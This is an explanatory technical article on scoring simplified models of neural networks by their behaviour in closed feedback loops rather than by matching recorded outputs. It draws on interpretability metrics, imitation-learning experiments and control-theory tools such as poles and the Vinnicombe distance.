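# Judging simplified models of neural networks by closed-loop behaviour rather than output matching

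## What is the difference between matching outputs and matching behaviour in a loop?

Interpretability research tries to explain how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Much of it uses a *simplified model*, a smaller or more readable model that serves as an explanation of all or part of a network. In *output matching*, researchers feed both models the same recorded inputs and measure how closely their outputs agree. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) describes this as the common way to score simplified models. It takes little effort, anyone can repeat it, and it is roughly the right check for a network that labels photographs one at a time. But the outputs of many networks change their next inputs. For example, a robot's network moves the robot's camera, and a chatbot's network takes in every word it has already produced.

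Suppose a neural network drives a car. An engineer records each camera frame and the network's command for an hour, then fits a small decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions about things like speed and distance to the kerb) to the recording. On frames held out of the fitting, the tree picks the network's command 99% of the time. The tree then drives the car itself. At ten frames a second, a 1% rate of disagreement means about one wrong command every ten seconds. Most of these do no harm, but sooner or later one leaves the car nearer the kerb than it ever got under the network's control. The camera then delivers a frame unlike any in the recording. The tree has never been tested on such a frame, so the 99% is very weak evidence about how it will respond, and its command there determines the next frame.

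The car example is invented, but *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2020) describes a similar experiment. The team trained decision trees to imitate two hand-written controllers, rather than neural networks, for vehicles in a traffic simulator. The trees chose among five levels of acceleration, and even the smallest agreed with the controllers on more than 90% of held-out data on average. The team then let the trees drive the vehicles and measured how long traffic ran before a collision or a standstill. More accurate trees generally did better, but the largest trees failed more often than medium-sized ones. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* (Bewley, 2020) reports that medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes as the largest, even though the largest matched their target on more than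 99.9% of unseen cases. The team guessed that a tree with fewer leaves may change acceleration less often and so drive more smoothly.

### The two tests in notation

In control engineering, the *plant* is the system that the actions affect, here the car and the road. The *controller*, or *policy*, chooses actions from observations. Here it is first the network and then the tree. The plant's *state* is whatever one must know about it now, such as position, heading and speed, to work out its future given the actions still to come. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states, inputs and outputs that a system produces as it runs.

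Write f for the network, g for the simplified model and P for the plant, so that taking action u in state x leads to the next state P(x, u). To keep things short, assume the controller sees the whole state. Let x(t) be the state at step t when f drives, and x′(t) the state when g drives. Output matching takes the *one-step error*, the difference between the two models' outputs on a single given input, and averages its size over the states that f visited:

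average over t of | g(x(t)) − f(x(t)) |

The loop test runs each model separately, from the same starting state and under the same disturbances, and compares the trajectories:

x(t+1) = P( x(t), f(x(t)) )

x′(t+1) = P( x′(t), g(x′(t)) )

In output matching, g never appears inside P. Its outputs are only scored, so a wrong output at one step affects only that step's score. In the loop test, every output passes through the plant and comes back as part of the next input. A model runs in *open loop* when its outputs do not affect its later inputs, and in *closed loop* when they help determine them. The recording of the driving network came from a closed loop, but f was the model in that loop, and g only received the frames afterwards.

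An intermediate test is to run g in the loop and compare its action at each state with the one f would have taken there. Bewley treats this as a separate measure from agreement on the states f reaches itself, because the two models gradually move into different regions. Researchers who train policies by imitation call this drift covariate shift.

One can compare trajectories by the position at each instant, by how often each model crashes, or by the overall distribution of states and actions. Bewley warns against comparing the two models' actions at the same points in time. If one car runs half a second behind the other, their actions may appear to differ throughout a bend even if both brake at the same spot before it.

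### What a loop does to an error

Loops can reduce errors as well as amplify them. Pearson's textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* gives the example of a car's cruise control set to 65 mph. An open-loop controller, which in engineers' usage is one that does not measure the quantity it controls, sets the throttle from the desired speed alone. A 1% slope then slows the car by 5 mph. A controller that reads the speedometer and corrects the throttle cuts the loss to about 0.05 mph, although the car then runs about 0.6 mph slow on the flat. The chapter also describes a loop that amplifies errors. If a public-address amplifier is turned up too far, sound travels from speaker to microphone repeatedly until the system squeals. Åström (2019) lists both effects in *Feedback Fundamentals*, describing feedback as a way to build good systems from bad components and as a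 possible cause of instability.

One equation is enough to show the two effects and to introduce the tools that control engineers use on them:

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t)

Here x is the state, u is the input, and a and b are fixed numbers. If the input is zero, x(t) is aᵗ times the starting value. If a is strictly between −1 and 1, the system is *stable*, meaning that a disturbance dies away and a bounded input produces a bounded state. If a is 1.2, a disturbance grows by a fifth at every step.

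*Gain* is the factor by which a system magnifies its input. If the input u is constant, the state of a stable system settles at b/(1 − a) times u. With a = 0.9 and b = 1, the gain is 10, so a steady error of 0.01 in the input eventually becomes an error of 0.1 in the state. When the input varies, the gain depends on how fast it varies.

The *transfer function* summarises this system in one expression, the ratio of state to input. If z stands for "advance by one step", the equation becomes z x = a x + b u, and the ratio is b/(z − a). A *pole* is a value of z that makes the denominator zero, here z = a. Systems with more state variables have more poles, some of them complex numbers. Bascetta's *Systems theory overview (discrete time systems)* gives the general rule that disturbances die out when all the poles lie inside the circle of radius 1, as long as none has cancelled out of the ratio.

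A controller closes the loop by setting u(t) = −K x(t), which pushes back in proportion to the state. Substituting gives x(t+1) = (a − bK) x(t), so the pole moves from a to a − bK. For example, with a = 1.2 and b = 1, the state grows without bound if there is no control. Setting K = 0.5 moves the pole to 0.7 and the state settles, but K = 2.5 moves it to −1.3 and the state oscillates with growing amplitude. A simplified model that gets K slightly wrong therefore shifts the pole of the whole loop, and whether the shift matters depends on a and b, which are properties of the plant. An output-matching score compares only the two controllers, so it doesn't take a and b into account.

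### The loops around a network

The driving network is the clearest case because its errors affect its later inputs through the physical world. Errors also affect later inputs for software agents built on language models when they call tools and act on the results. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a static predictor, y = f(x), with an agent whose success or failure depends on a whole trajectory of states, actions and observations. The paper counts even a network with internal recurrence as static if it is judged one prediction at a time. Whether a network is "in a loop" therefore depends partly on which of its behaviours someone wants to explain.

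A language model generating text forms a closed loop without an outside world. The network assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one), a sampling step picks a token, and the lengthened text becomes the next input. The plant here is little more than the growing text. Researchers usually score such models by *teacher forcing*, which breaks the loop by feeding in the recorded text at every step, regardless of what the model would have produced. In *free-running*, the model continues from its own earlier outputs. An agent that uses tools has both this token loop and a loop through the outside world, and the token loop runs many times within each tool call.

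Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and applying a network repeatedly. In each pass, the network takes in a partly cleaned image and helps produce a slightly cleaner one, so any error carries over into the next pass. The user sets the number of passes in advance, so the process has a fixed length, unlike a conversation or a drive.

A simplified model can also guide changes to the network instead of replacing it. Someone uses an explanation to decide how to alter the network's internal activations, looks at the effect, and alters them again. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) treats the transformer's internal state as the plant and the explanation as an *observer*, an estimate of an internal state or effect that helps choose an intervention. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) works out the simplest version, in which the controller edits the activations along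 one fixed direction at each step, by K times the remaining error estimated by the observer. If one unit of edit moves the observer's estimate by r, the estimated error is multiplied by 1 − K r at each step, and that factor is the pole of this loop. The pole describes only the *estimated* error. If the estimate was off by 0.2 at the start, the loop can converge and leave the true quantity about 0.2 from its target.

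One of these loops can sit inside another. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) pairs a linear observer with a controller, which adds a correction to the internal state of a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions. An error in the observer can feed back to it both through the model's activations and through the robot's surroundings.

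### Layers form a cascade

A good deal of interpretability work simplifies parts of a network instead of the whole, with tools that Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, survey:

- A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary and rebuilds the activations from those.
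- A *transcoder* has the same form, but learns to produce the next layer's activations from the current ones.
- A *circuit* is a set of a network's components, with the connections between them, that together carry out some particular behaviour.

Swapping a few such pieces into a copy of the network produces a *replacement model*. If a transcoder at layer 3 is slightly wrong, layer 4 receives something the original network would not have given it, and the error carries through to the output. This partly resembles the car drifting towards the kerb, but stacked layers are connected in series, as a cascade, which Lanari's *Interconnected systems* distinguishes from parallel and feedback connections. Errors accumulate along a cascade, and later layers can magnify them, but nothing comes back to layer 3 during that pass. This is true even with attention, which lets a transformer use earlier positions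 in the text, because each layer uses only what the layers below it computed at those positions. The error returns to the bottom of the network only when the model samples a token and takes it as input.

A loop of 50 steps is a cascade of 50 copies laid end to end, so the step-by-step arithmetic of error growth is the same for both. Three features of a loop carry over less easily to a single pass through a network. The same imperfect g acts at every step, so a consistent bias can push errors in the same direction each time. The plant responds between one copy and the next. And a loop may have no last step, so one has to ask whether errors stay bounded over time, which is not a concern for a network of fixed depth. If a replacement model's errors stay small from bottom to top in a single pass, that is fairly weak evidence about how it would run on its own output.

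### No agreed measure

"Closed-loop fidelity" has no single agreed definition in interpretability. *ORCAID* (2026), for example, fits rule-based models to policies trained by reinforcement learning, and reports both the squared error and the ratio of the rewards that the simplified model and the original policy earn. Quite different trajectories can earn similar rewards, so a ratio near one does not show that the simplified model follows the same trajectory as the original policy.

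The word "faithfulness" has no settled meaning either, and can refer to outputs, to responses under intervention, or to internal mechanism. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), on using open models to explain proprietary ones, separates observational, causal and structural agreement. It finds that two models can match in predictions or in mechanisms yet differ in attributions, the credit they give to parts of the input. It also says that the right framework may still need to evolve. Anyone who wants to know what a simplified model must do in a loop has to piece together the answer from control theory, imitation learning research, and the few interpretability experiments that closed the loop.

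Bewley would question whether an explanation should be run in the loop. In his view, a researcher wants either to replace the network or to understand it. The first goal calls for scoring how well the simplified model does the task, and the second calls for scoring how well it agrees with the network. Running the explanation as a policy for the second goal makes no more sense to him than fielding sports analytics software in a soccer match. He is right that crash rate is a poor measure of fidelity, because a tree that drives better than the network is to that extent an inaccurate account of it.

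But the argument does not rule out comparing trajectories. Someone who uses the tree to explain why the car stays in its lane is making a claim about a trajectory, and if the tree leaves the lane when it drives, the explanation is missing something. Park, de Polavieja and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* that a model of a brain should both predict neural recordings and produce meaningful behaviour when coupled to a body and an environment. Bewley himself allows that agreement on the network's own states is only the default, and that other states may matter more for some questions. For example, an engineer may want to know what the network would do after a skid, but the recording may not contain any states after a skid.

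## How are simplified models of networks usually scored?

Four scores are commonly used to compare a network with a simplified model of it. Each averages over inputs chosen before the simplified model runs, but the scores compare different things on those inputs and can rank the same two simplified models in opposite orders.

### Counting matching answers

Suppose the network chooses from a list of options, such as the five levels of acceleration in Bewley's traffic experiment or the next token in a text. The simplest score is the share of recorded inputs on which both models choose the same option:

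agreement = (number of inputs x where g(x) = f(x)) / (number of inputs)

The driving tree's 99% was a score of this kind. Such scores are easy to understand and can be computed without access to the network's internals, but they mostly reflect common actions. If a network holds its speed in 95% of frames, a rule that always holds speed will agree with it 95% of the time, even though the rule never brakes.

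The count also doesn't measure how close the network came to choosing something else. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) describes two cases in which disabling a circuit inside a language model left the top answer essentially unchanged but shrank its lead over the alternatives. A count of matching answers would not have shown this effect. The lead matters if the model samples its next token, because other tokens come up more often when the lead is smaller.

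### R-squared and unexplained variance

When the output is a number, such as a steering angle, or a list of numbers, such as a layer's activations, researchers often compare the squared error with how much the network's own output varies. The result is the *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU), and R² is what remains:

FVU = average of (g(x) − f(x))² / variance of f(x)

R² = 1 − FVU

A perfect match has an R² of 1. Always guessing the network's average output gives 0, and a model that does worse gets a negative R².

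Eshbaugh used R² to score linear models fitted to networks' outputs. On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the linear model matched the network with an R² of 0.92. Against the actual costs, it reached 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear model fitted directly to the costs, so it had lost the network's advantage over an ordinary linear model. The score also depends on the inputs used to calculate it. On California house prices, R² was about 0.65 for the middle 80% of homes by income and 0.289 for the lowest tenth.

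Small, steady errors barely lower R². If the network's output has a standard deviation of 1, a constant bias of 0.01 lowers R² by only 0.0001, but the stable loop in the previous section would magnify that bias tenfold.

### KL divergence

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the simplified model's probabilities p_g are from the network's p_f:

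KL = sum over tokens of p_f(token) × log( p_f(token) / p_g(token) )

The KL divergence between the network's and the simplified model's next-token distributions is zero when the two are identical, and large when the simplified model gives very little probability to a token that is likely under the network. Researchers usually average it over the positions in recorded text, which makes it a teacher-forced score.

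KL and the count of matching answers can easily give conflicting results. For example, with a vocabulary of two tokens, if the network gives them 51% and 49% and the simplified model gives them 49% and 51%, the top answers differ but the KL is only 0.0008. If the network gives them 90% and 10% and the simplified model gives them 60% and 40%, the top answers match but the KL is about 0.23, nearly 300 times as large.

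### Normalised circuit faithfulness

A circuit can't run on its own because its components need inputs from the rest of the network, so researchers keep the whole network and overwrite the activations outside the circuit. A typical test sentence is "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave the keys to", which should continue with "Mary". Researchers also write a corrupted version that removes the clue, for example by changing the second "John" to a third name. The metric m is often the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", where a *logit* is the raw score a network gives a token before converting scores to probabilities.

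With some invented numbers, the calculation goes like this:

1. The network runs on the clean sentence, and m is 3.5.
2. It runs on the corrupted sentence, and m is 0.5.
3. It runs on the clean sentence again, but with the activations outside the circuit overwritten by those from the corrupted run. Now m is 2.9.

faithfulness = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.8

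The circuit recovers 80% of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs. "Faithfulness" here refers to outputs under one particular intervention. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) gives a general target of 80% or more, while *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) requires 85%.

The score can fall below 0 or above 1. If m in the third run were 4.1, the score would be 1.2, and if m were 0.2, the score would be −0.1. When the clean and corrupted runs give nearly the same m, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio means very little. The software library presented in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) marks such scores as invalid.

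Averaging can also hide failures. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) divides one dataset average by another, so errors on different prompts can cancel. Suppose two prompts both have a clean m of 3.5 and a corrupted m of 0.5, and the circuit gives 5.3 on the first and 0.5 on the second. The average is still 2.9 and the score is still 0.8, although the circuit recovers nothing on the second prompt. The paper also tests *completeness* by overwriting the circuit itself and checking that the behaviour disappears.

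Researchers also have to choose what to overwrite activations with. Besides activations from a corrupted prompt, they use zeros or averages over many prompts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for the network. According to Seth and colleagues, changing this choice alone can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits.

### Which inputs the scores cover

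| Score | Inputs it averages over | What the simplified model's output affects |
|---|---|---|
| Matching answers | Recorded states or prompts | Only the score, if g is a complete model |
| R² or FVU | Recorded inputs, or a layer's activations on recorded text | Only the score, if each layer gets the network's original activations |
| KL divergence | Positions in recorded text | Later layers in the same pass, if g replaces part of the network |
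| Circuit faithfulness | Pairs of clean and corrupted prompts | Later layers in the same pass |

The simplified model's output does not help determine the next state, prompt or token in any row. However, the tests in the last two rows let errors pass up through the layers, so they are somewhat harder than scoring each layer separately.

### Disagreements without a loop

The two-token example used invented numbers. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often such reversals happen among circuits that four automated methods found in language models, in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* They compared pairs of circuits of equal size, scoring each circuit by KL on 100 prompts and by how often its answers matched the network's on another 100. The circuit with the better KL matched fewer of the network's answers in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

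Some of these reversals are probably noise, since 100 prompts are too few to tell two nearly equal circuits apart. In a related test, where the team made circuits by randomly editing published ones, the reversal rate was 4.4% to 7.8%. In those reversals, the circuit with the better KL was on average only one to four percentage points worse at matching answers. But 333 of them involved a difference of at least five points, which is harder to dismiss as noise.

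The overwriting seems to be part of the cause, because it gives the circuit's components inputs they wouldn't receive in the intact network. When the team restored some of the intact network's signals in 100 persistent reversals, 96 flipped back. The team had selected those 100 cases, so we can't infer how many reversals in general have this cause. The choice of replacement also clearly matters. On a task where the model completes a range of years, using zeros instead of activations from other prompts to compute KL raised the reversal rate among edited circuits from 4.4% to 53.4%.

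FVU and KL can also give conflicting results for whole replacement models. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) compares two ways of simplifying a transformer's MLP layers, the blocks of neurons that process each position in the text separately. One uses transcoders, and the other keeps only the most active neurons in each layer, usually between 32 and 128.

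On Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, the pruned neurons initially had a high KL and an FVU above 1, which is worse than a constant guess. The researchers then trained a linear correction to the output of each pruned layer. This brought the KL below that of the transcoders, but the FVU remained substantially higher than theirs. Further corrections lowered the FVU without improving the KL. The same pattern appeared in other models.

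The transcoders are better at reproducing what each layer computes, while the corrected neurons are better at reproducing the network's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. That seems plausible, but they trained the correction partly to reduce KL, and they used the same collection of web text for training and comparison, so its low KL is partly a result of optimising for the test. A third measure, the Replacement Score, measures how much of the traced influence from input to output runs through the simplified features instead of through leftover error. At practical sizes, one family of transcoders scores higher than the neurons on this measure, but another does not.

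A good reconstruction may not recover the right parts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions. Two kinds of sparse autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only three directions.

### Agreement on unfamiliar inputs

How well does a high score carry over to inputs missing from the recording, like the frames that the drifting car met? Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, studied this in small transformers. They simplified attention heads, the components that control how much each position in a text draws on other positions. A head does this by comparing a vector at the current position, the query, with a vector at each available position, the key. The team tried three simplifications:

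- keeping only the few directions along which the keys and queries vary most, which they found by singular value decomposition
- replacing each key and query with the nearest of a small set of cluster centres
- putting all the attention on the single best-matching position

The main task was to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. When the team cut the keys and queries from 32 dimensions to four, the simplified model matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions. The reduced vectors seemed to preserve whether a bracket's depth was odd or even but lose the finer distinctions that unfamiliar patterns require.

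The third simplification erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original closely except on strings nested more deeply than those in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model did slightly better. Anyone using it to predict the original's failures would have been too optimistic.

The team then trained larger models to predict the next character in Java functions and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They counted matching predictions only where the original model was correct. Agreement was consistently lower on the unseen languages. The biggest drop came from simplifying one attention head that helps copy words from earlier in the function. Reducing it to 16 of its 64 dimensions lowered agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages.

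However, the team found no discernible gap on more deeply nested Java, or on a test in which models had to use a familiar verb in new combinations. The models were small, and the team simplified only one component at a time. They suggest that fitting the simplification to more varied data might help in some cases, but warn that a feature can matter a great deal for unfamiliar inputs and still account for little of the variance.

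More recently, Rai and colleagues found similar failures in larger models, even when the new inputs belonged to the same task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing details such as sentence structure or the number of people mentioned. For each variant, they found a circuit in up to three language models, then scored it on the prompts for another variant. Out of 136 pairs, both circuits transferred in 43, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box, followed by a question about one of the boxes. A circuit from Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.93 when the question was about the first object listed, but only 0.27 when it was about the eighth.

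A high score on a mixed dataset doesn't rule this problem out. The same team combined arithmetic prompts with box prompts and extracted a single circuit, which scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit they had extracted from arithmetic prompts alone scored −0.17 on boxes. The mixed circuit apparently combined parts of two mechanisms, but this wasn't visible in its faithfulness score.

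Other studies compare the circuits themselves. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small uses different circuits for differently worded prompts on the same grammatical task. However, differences in structure alone are weaker evidence than failed transfer. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task, using sets of common and rare tokens. The circuits looked different but transferred broadly, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of their performance. Rai and colleagues likewise found that circuits for their own copying task transferred in both directions in all nine pairs. A circuit seems to keep working on new inputs unless they call for a different computation.

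When scoring a circuit, many studies keep every outgoing connection from a selected component, including connections that the search didn't select. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised the circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

### Matching predictions and matching responses

Another way to go beyond recorded outputs is to change an input and see whether both models' outputs move in the same way. *Surrogate Fidelity* does this for eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The "surrogate", or stand-in, is itself a full-sized network, so this is not strictly a test of simplified models. But the gap it measures could affect any stand-in. It defines four levels of agreement:

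- *Prediction fidelity* compares the models' log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by that of the other.
- *Attribution fidelity* compares how much the log-odds change when the researchers delete one piece of the prompt.
- *Mechanistic fidelity* compares what happens inside the models, such as their attention patterns or the size and direction of the change in their internal state.
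- *Cross-level fidelity* asks whether measurements inside the surrogate predict the other model's attributions.

For yes-or-no questions, each comparison uses r², the squared correlation. Unlike the R² above, r² ignores scale. A controller that always pushed twice as hard as the original would have an r² of 1, even if the doubled push made the loop unstable.

On a set of 3,270 yes-or-no reading questions, the median prediction fidelity was 0.718 and the median attribution fidelity was 0.451. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, the medians were 0.719 and 0.168. Across all the benchmarks, prediction fidelity exceeded attribution fidelity in 360 of 385 comparisons. Attention patterns were even more misleading. Their median agreement was 0.904, but one model's attention barely predicted another's attributions (r² = 0.002).

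Much of the gap between predictions and attributions comes from pooling questions with different answers. Two models that are usually right will both lean towards "true" on one group and "false" on the other, which is enough to produce a high correlation. Among questions whose correct answer was "true", the sentence-level medians were 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for attributions. For "false" they were 0.407 and 0.429. Among questions that both models got right, attribution fidelity was clearly higher than prediction fidelity, but predictions on those questions span a narrow range, which can by itself lower their correlation. The pooled figure overstates agreement mostly because it rises so much when the models reach the same answer.

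Responses to changed inputs are also more relevant to closed-loop behaviour, because stability depends partly on how strongly the controller reacts to the state (K in the previous section). Matching outputs on a few recorded states may not determine K well.

### The case for output matching

Output matching takes little work. Someone can record the network once and score a thousand simplified models on the recording, without using a simulator or letting an untested model drive a car. *Surrogate Fidelity* could include commercial models because its prediction scores need only the probabilities that some companies' interfaces return. It calls prediction fidelity "a useful screen", and in Bewley's traffic experiment more accurate trees generally drove better, up to a point.

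Giving both models the same input also helps to locate errors, because any difference between their outputs then comes from the models. Once two cars have drifted apart, a later difference may come from the simplified model, the different view, or both. Friedman and colleagues traced their largest gap to one copying head by sorting mismatches by type of character and by attention head. That would be much harder with two programs that had already diverged. Tests in which a replacement model continues from its own output, which a later section covers, have this difficulty.

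A large mismatch in the final output is informative even without a loop test. Eshbaugh fitted a linear model to a network that had learned the function x·sin(x), and the model's R² of −0.01 is enough to show that it doesn't explain the network's outputs. Feedback in a loop might still correct the model's errors, as it does in cruise control, but then the good result would be due to the feedback. A large error at one layer, however, is a reason to check the output before rejecting the model, because the pruned neurons had a high FVU inside the network and still predicted its next token better than the transcoders did.

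## Can two models agree in open loop and differ in closed loop?

They can, and two models that disagree badly in open loop can also behave almost identically in closed loop. Karl Johan Åström and Richard Murray give an example of each case in their textbook *Feedback Systems*, using three linear systems small enough to check by hand. These systems model a plant rather than a network, but the stability of a simple loop depends on the product of plant and controller, so the same algebra applies to a simplified controller.

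These systems change continuously instead of in steps, so the variable s, which stands for "rate of change of", takes the place of z. The first two are:

P1 = 100 / (s + 1)

P2 = 100 / ((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²)

In P1, the output y changes at the rate −y + 100u, where u is the input. P2 is the same system with two extra lags of 0.025 seconds each, which a slow valve or sensor can cause. A continuous system is stable if all its poles have negative real parts. P1 has a pole at −1, and P2 has poles at −1 and −40, so both are stable.

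### Similar responses, different loops

A common way to compare such systems is the *step response*, the output after the input jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there. Both outputs rise to 100 over several seconds. P2 lags P1 by about 0.05 seconds, and the two curves are never more than 4.5 apart. As a simplified model of P2, P1 has an R² of about 0.997 over the first six seconds.

JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?*, a worked example in a software library's documentation, adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to points on the curve. It says that telling which model fits better would then be very difficult. That is true by eye, but a least-squares comparison of the two candidates would still pick the right one more than 99% of the time, because P2 lags behind throughout. The recording therefore contains the difference, but the difference barely affects R².

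Now let the input be u = r − y, where r is the output someone wants. This is *unit negative feedback*, and it turns a system P into P/(1 + P). For P1 the result is

100 / (s + 101)

The pole has moved from −1 to −101, and the loop settles within a few hundredths of a second. For P2, the denominator becomes

(s + 1)(0.025s + 1)² + 100 = 0.000625s³ + 0.050625s² + 1.05s + 101

The *Routh condition* tests whether all the roots of such a polynomial have negative real parts. For a cubic with positive coefficients, this holds exactly when the product of the middle two coefficients exceeds the product of the outer two. Here the middle product is 0.050625 × 1.05, or about 0.0532, and the outer product is 0.000625 × 101, or about 0.0631. The condition fails, so the loop is unstable. Its output oscillates about seven times a second, and the oscillations double in size roughly every half second. Someone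 using P1 to predict this loop would have expected it to be fast and well behaved.

The numbers are not finely tuned. If k replaces 100 in P2, the loop is unstable for every k above about 84.

### Different responses, similar loops

The third system differs from P1 by one sign:

P3 = 100 / (s − 1)

The larger P3's output becomes, the faster it grows. Five seconds into a step test, P1 has reached 99 and P3 about 14,700. Under unit negative feedback, P3 becomes 100/(s + 99). For a desired output of 1, the loop with P1 settles at 0.990 and the loop with P3 at 1.010, at almost the same speed. P3 therefore predicts the closed-loop behaviour of P1 very well, even though it would fail an open-loop output-matching test.

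The MathWorks manual page for the MATLAB function *gapmetric* gives a less extreme pair, 1/(s + 0.001) and 1/(s − 0.001). The first is stable and the second isn't, but the same simple controller stabilises both and makes them respond nearly identically.

### Why a small lag can matter more than a large error

If a sine wave goes into a stable linear system, a sine wave of the same frequency eventually comes out, changed in size and shifted in time. The *loop gain* is the factor by which the wave's size changes in one trip through the controller and the plant. The *phase lag* is the delay expressed as an angle, where a full cycle is 360°. Under unit feedback the controller passes the error on unchanged, so the loop gain is the size of P.

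The formula P/(1 + P) explains both examples. Where P is very large in magnitude, the ratio is close to 1 whatever the exact value of P. For a constant input, P1 is 100 and P3 is −100, but the ratios are 100/101 and 100/99. Where P is very small, the ratio is close to P, and feedback has little effect. Small differences in P matter most where the loop gain is near one, because P can come close to −1 there and make the denominator almost zero. At P = −1, the gain is one and the lag is 180°, so a correction that should oppose a disturbance arrives half a cycle late and adds to it.

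The gain of P1 falls to one at about 16 cycles per second, where its lag is 89°, well short of 180°. The extra lags in P2 add only 3° to a signal with a six-second cycle, which is why the step responses look alike. At 6.5 cycles per second, the extra lags add 91°, bringing P2's total lag to 180° while its gain is still 1.19, so a disturbance comes back larger and in the same direction. P1 and P3 have the same gain at every frequency, and at 16 cycles per second their lags differ by about one degree.

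(P3 also has a lag close to 180° for slow signals, where its gain is near 100, and its loop is stable all the same. The simple rule about lag is for systems that are stable on their own. For the others, engineers plot the frequency response as a curve, the *Nyquist plot*, and count how often it circles the point −1.)

Whether output matching catches the problem therefore depends on the input. The R² of P1 as a model of P2 was 0.997 on a step, which consists mostly of slow signals, but would be about −4.3 on a steady oscillation at 6.5 cycles per second. Friedman and colleagues give a similar warning about low-variance features in transformers.

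Åström's rule is that a loop stays stable if the relative error in P is below 1/|T| at every frequency, where C is the controller and T = PC/(1 + PC) is the closed-loop response. When P1 stands in for P2, the relative error is only 0.05 for the six-second cycle, where the limit is about 1.01. At 6.5 cycles per second the error is 1.12, which exceeds the limit of 1.09. The rule can't be applied to P1 and P3 because it requires the difference between the two systems to be stable.

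### The Vinnicombe distance

One way to measure the distance between two systems is the *worst-case gain*, or H-infinity norm, of their difference. This is the largest factor by which the difference can amplify any input, where a signal's size is the square root of its energy. JuliaControl computes 4.84 for P1 and P2 and infinity for P1 and P3. By this measure P2 is closer to P1 than P3 is, although P3 behaves more like P1 in closed loop.

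Control engineers have a measure designed for this purpose, the *Vinnicombe distance* or ν-gap (pronounced "nu-gap"). At each frequency, one calculates

d = |P1 − P2| / √( (1 + |P1|²)(1 + |P2|²) )

If the two systems meet a *winding-number condition*, explained below, the distance is the largest value of d over all frequencies. Otherwise it is 1, the highest possible value. Guerrero, Sandberg and Rojas (2026), in *Data-Driven Estimation of Vinnicombe metric*, describe d as the straight-line distance between two points after projecting the plane onto a sphere. All very large values land near the top of the sphere, whatever their sign, so 100 and −100 are close together, while 1 and −1 are on opposite sides.

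For P1 and P3 the distance can be worked out by hand. Write k for the 100 in both, and set s = iω, where ω is the frequency in radians per second:

|P1 − P3| = 2k / (1 + ω²)

1 + |P1|² = 1 + |P3|² = (1 + ω² + k²) / (1 + ω²)

d = 2k / (1 + ω² + k²)

This is largest at ω = 0, where it equals 2k/(1 + k²). For k = 100, this gives 200/10,001, or about 0.02. JuliaControl's software gives the same figure, and a distance of 0.888 between P1 and P2. That larger distance occurs at about ten cycles per second, between the frequencies at which the gains of P2 and P1 fall to one.

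*Robust Performance*, a page on the textbook's companion site, FBSwiki, states the winding-number condition in terms of zeros, the values of s at which an expression equals zero. For this pair, 1 + P1(s)P1(−s) and 1 + P3(s)P1(−s) must have the same number of zeros with positive real parts. The zeros of the first expression are ±√(1 + k²), and those of the second are 1 + k and 1 − k. When k is 100, each expression has one positive zero, so the condition holds.

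When k is below 1, the second expression has two positive zeros and the condition fails, so the distance is set to 1. With k = 0.1, the formula for d alone would give about 0.2, wrongly suggesting that P1 and P3 are fairly close. Under unit feedback the loop with P1 is stable, but the feedback is too weak to stabilise P3, whose pole only moves from 1 to 0.9.

### What a small distance guarantees

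The guarantee depends on how robust the original loop is, as measured by its *stability margin*, b. The margin is zero for an unstable loop and at most 1. According to MathWorks, 1/b is the gain from disturbances at the plant's input and output to the signals at the controller, so a loop with a small b strongly amplifies some disturbances.

If two plants are a distance δ apart, any controller whose margin with the first is greater than δ will also stabilise the second. Guerrero and colleagues state this as an if-and-only-if result, so no lower threshold would guarantee stability for every controller. P1 under unit feedback has a margin of 0.71. P3 is 0.02 from P1, so unit feedback must stabilise it too. P2 is 0.89 from P1, so stability is not guaranteed, and the loop is unstable.

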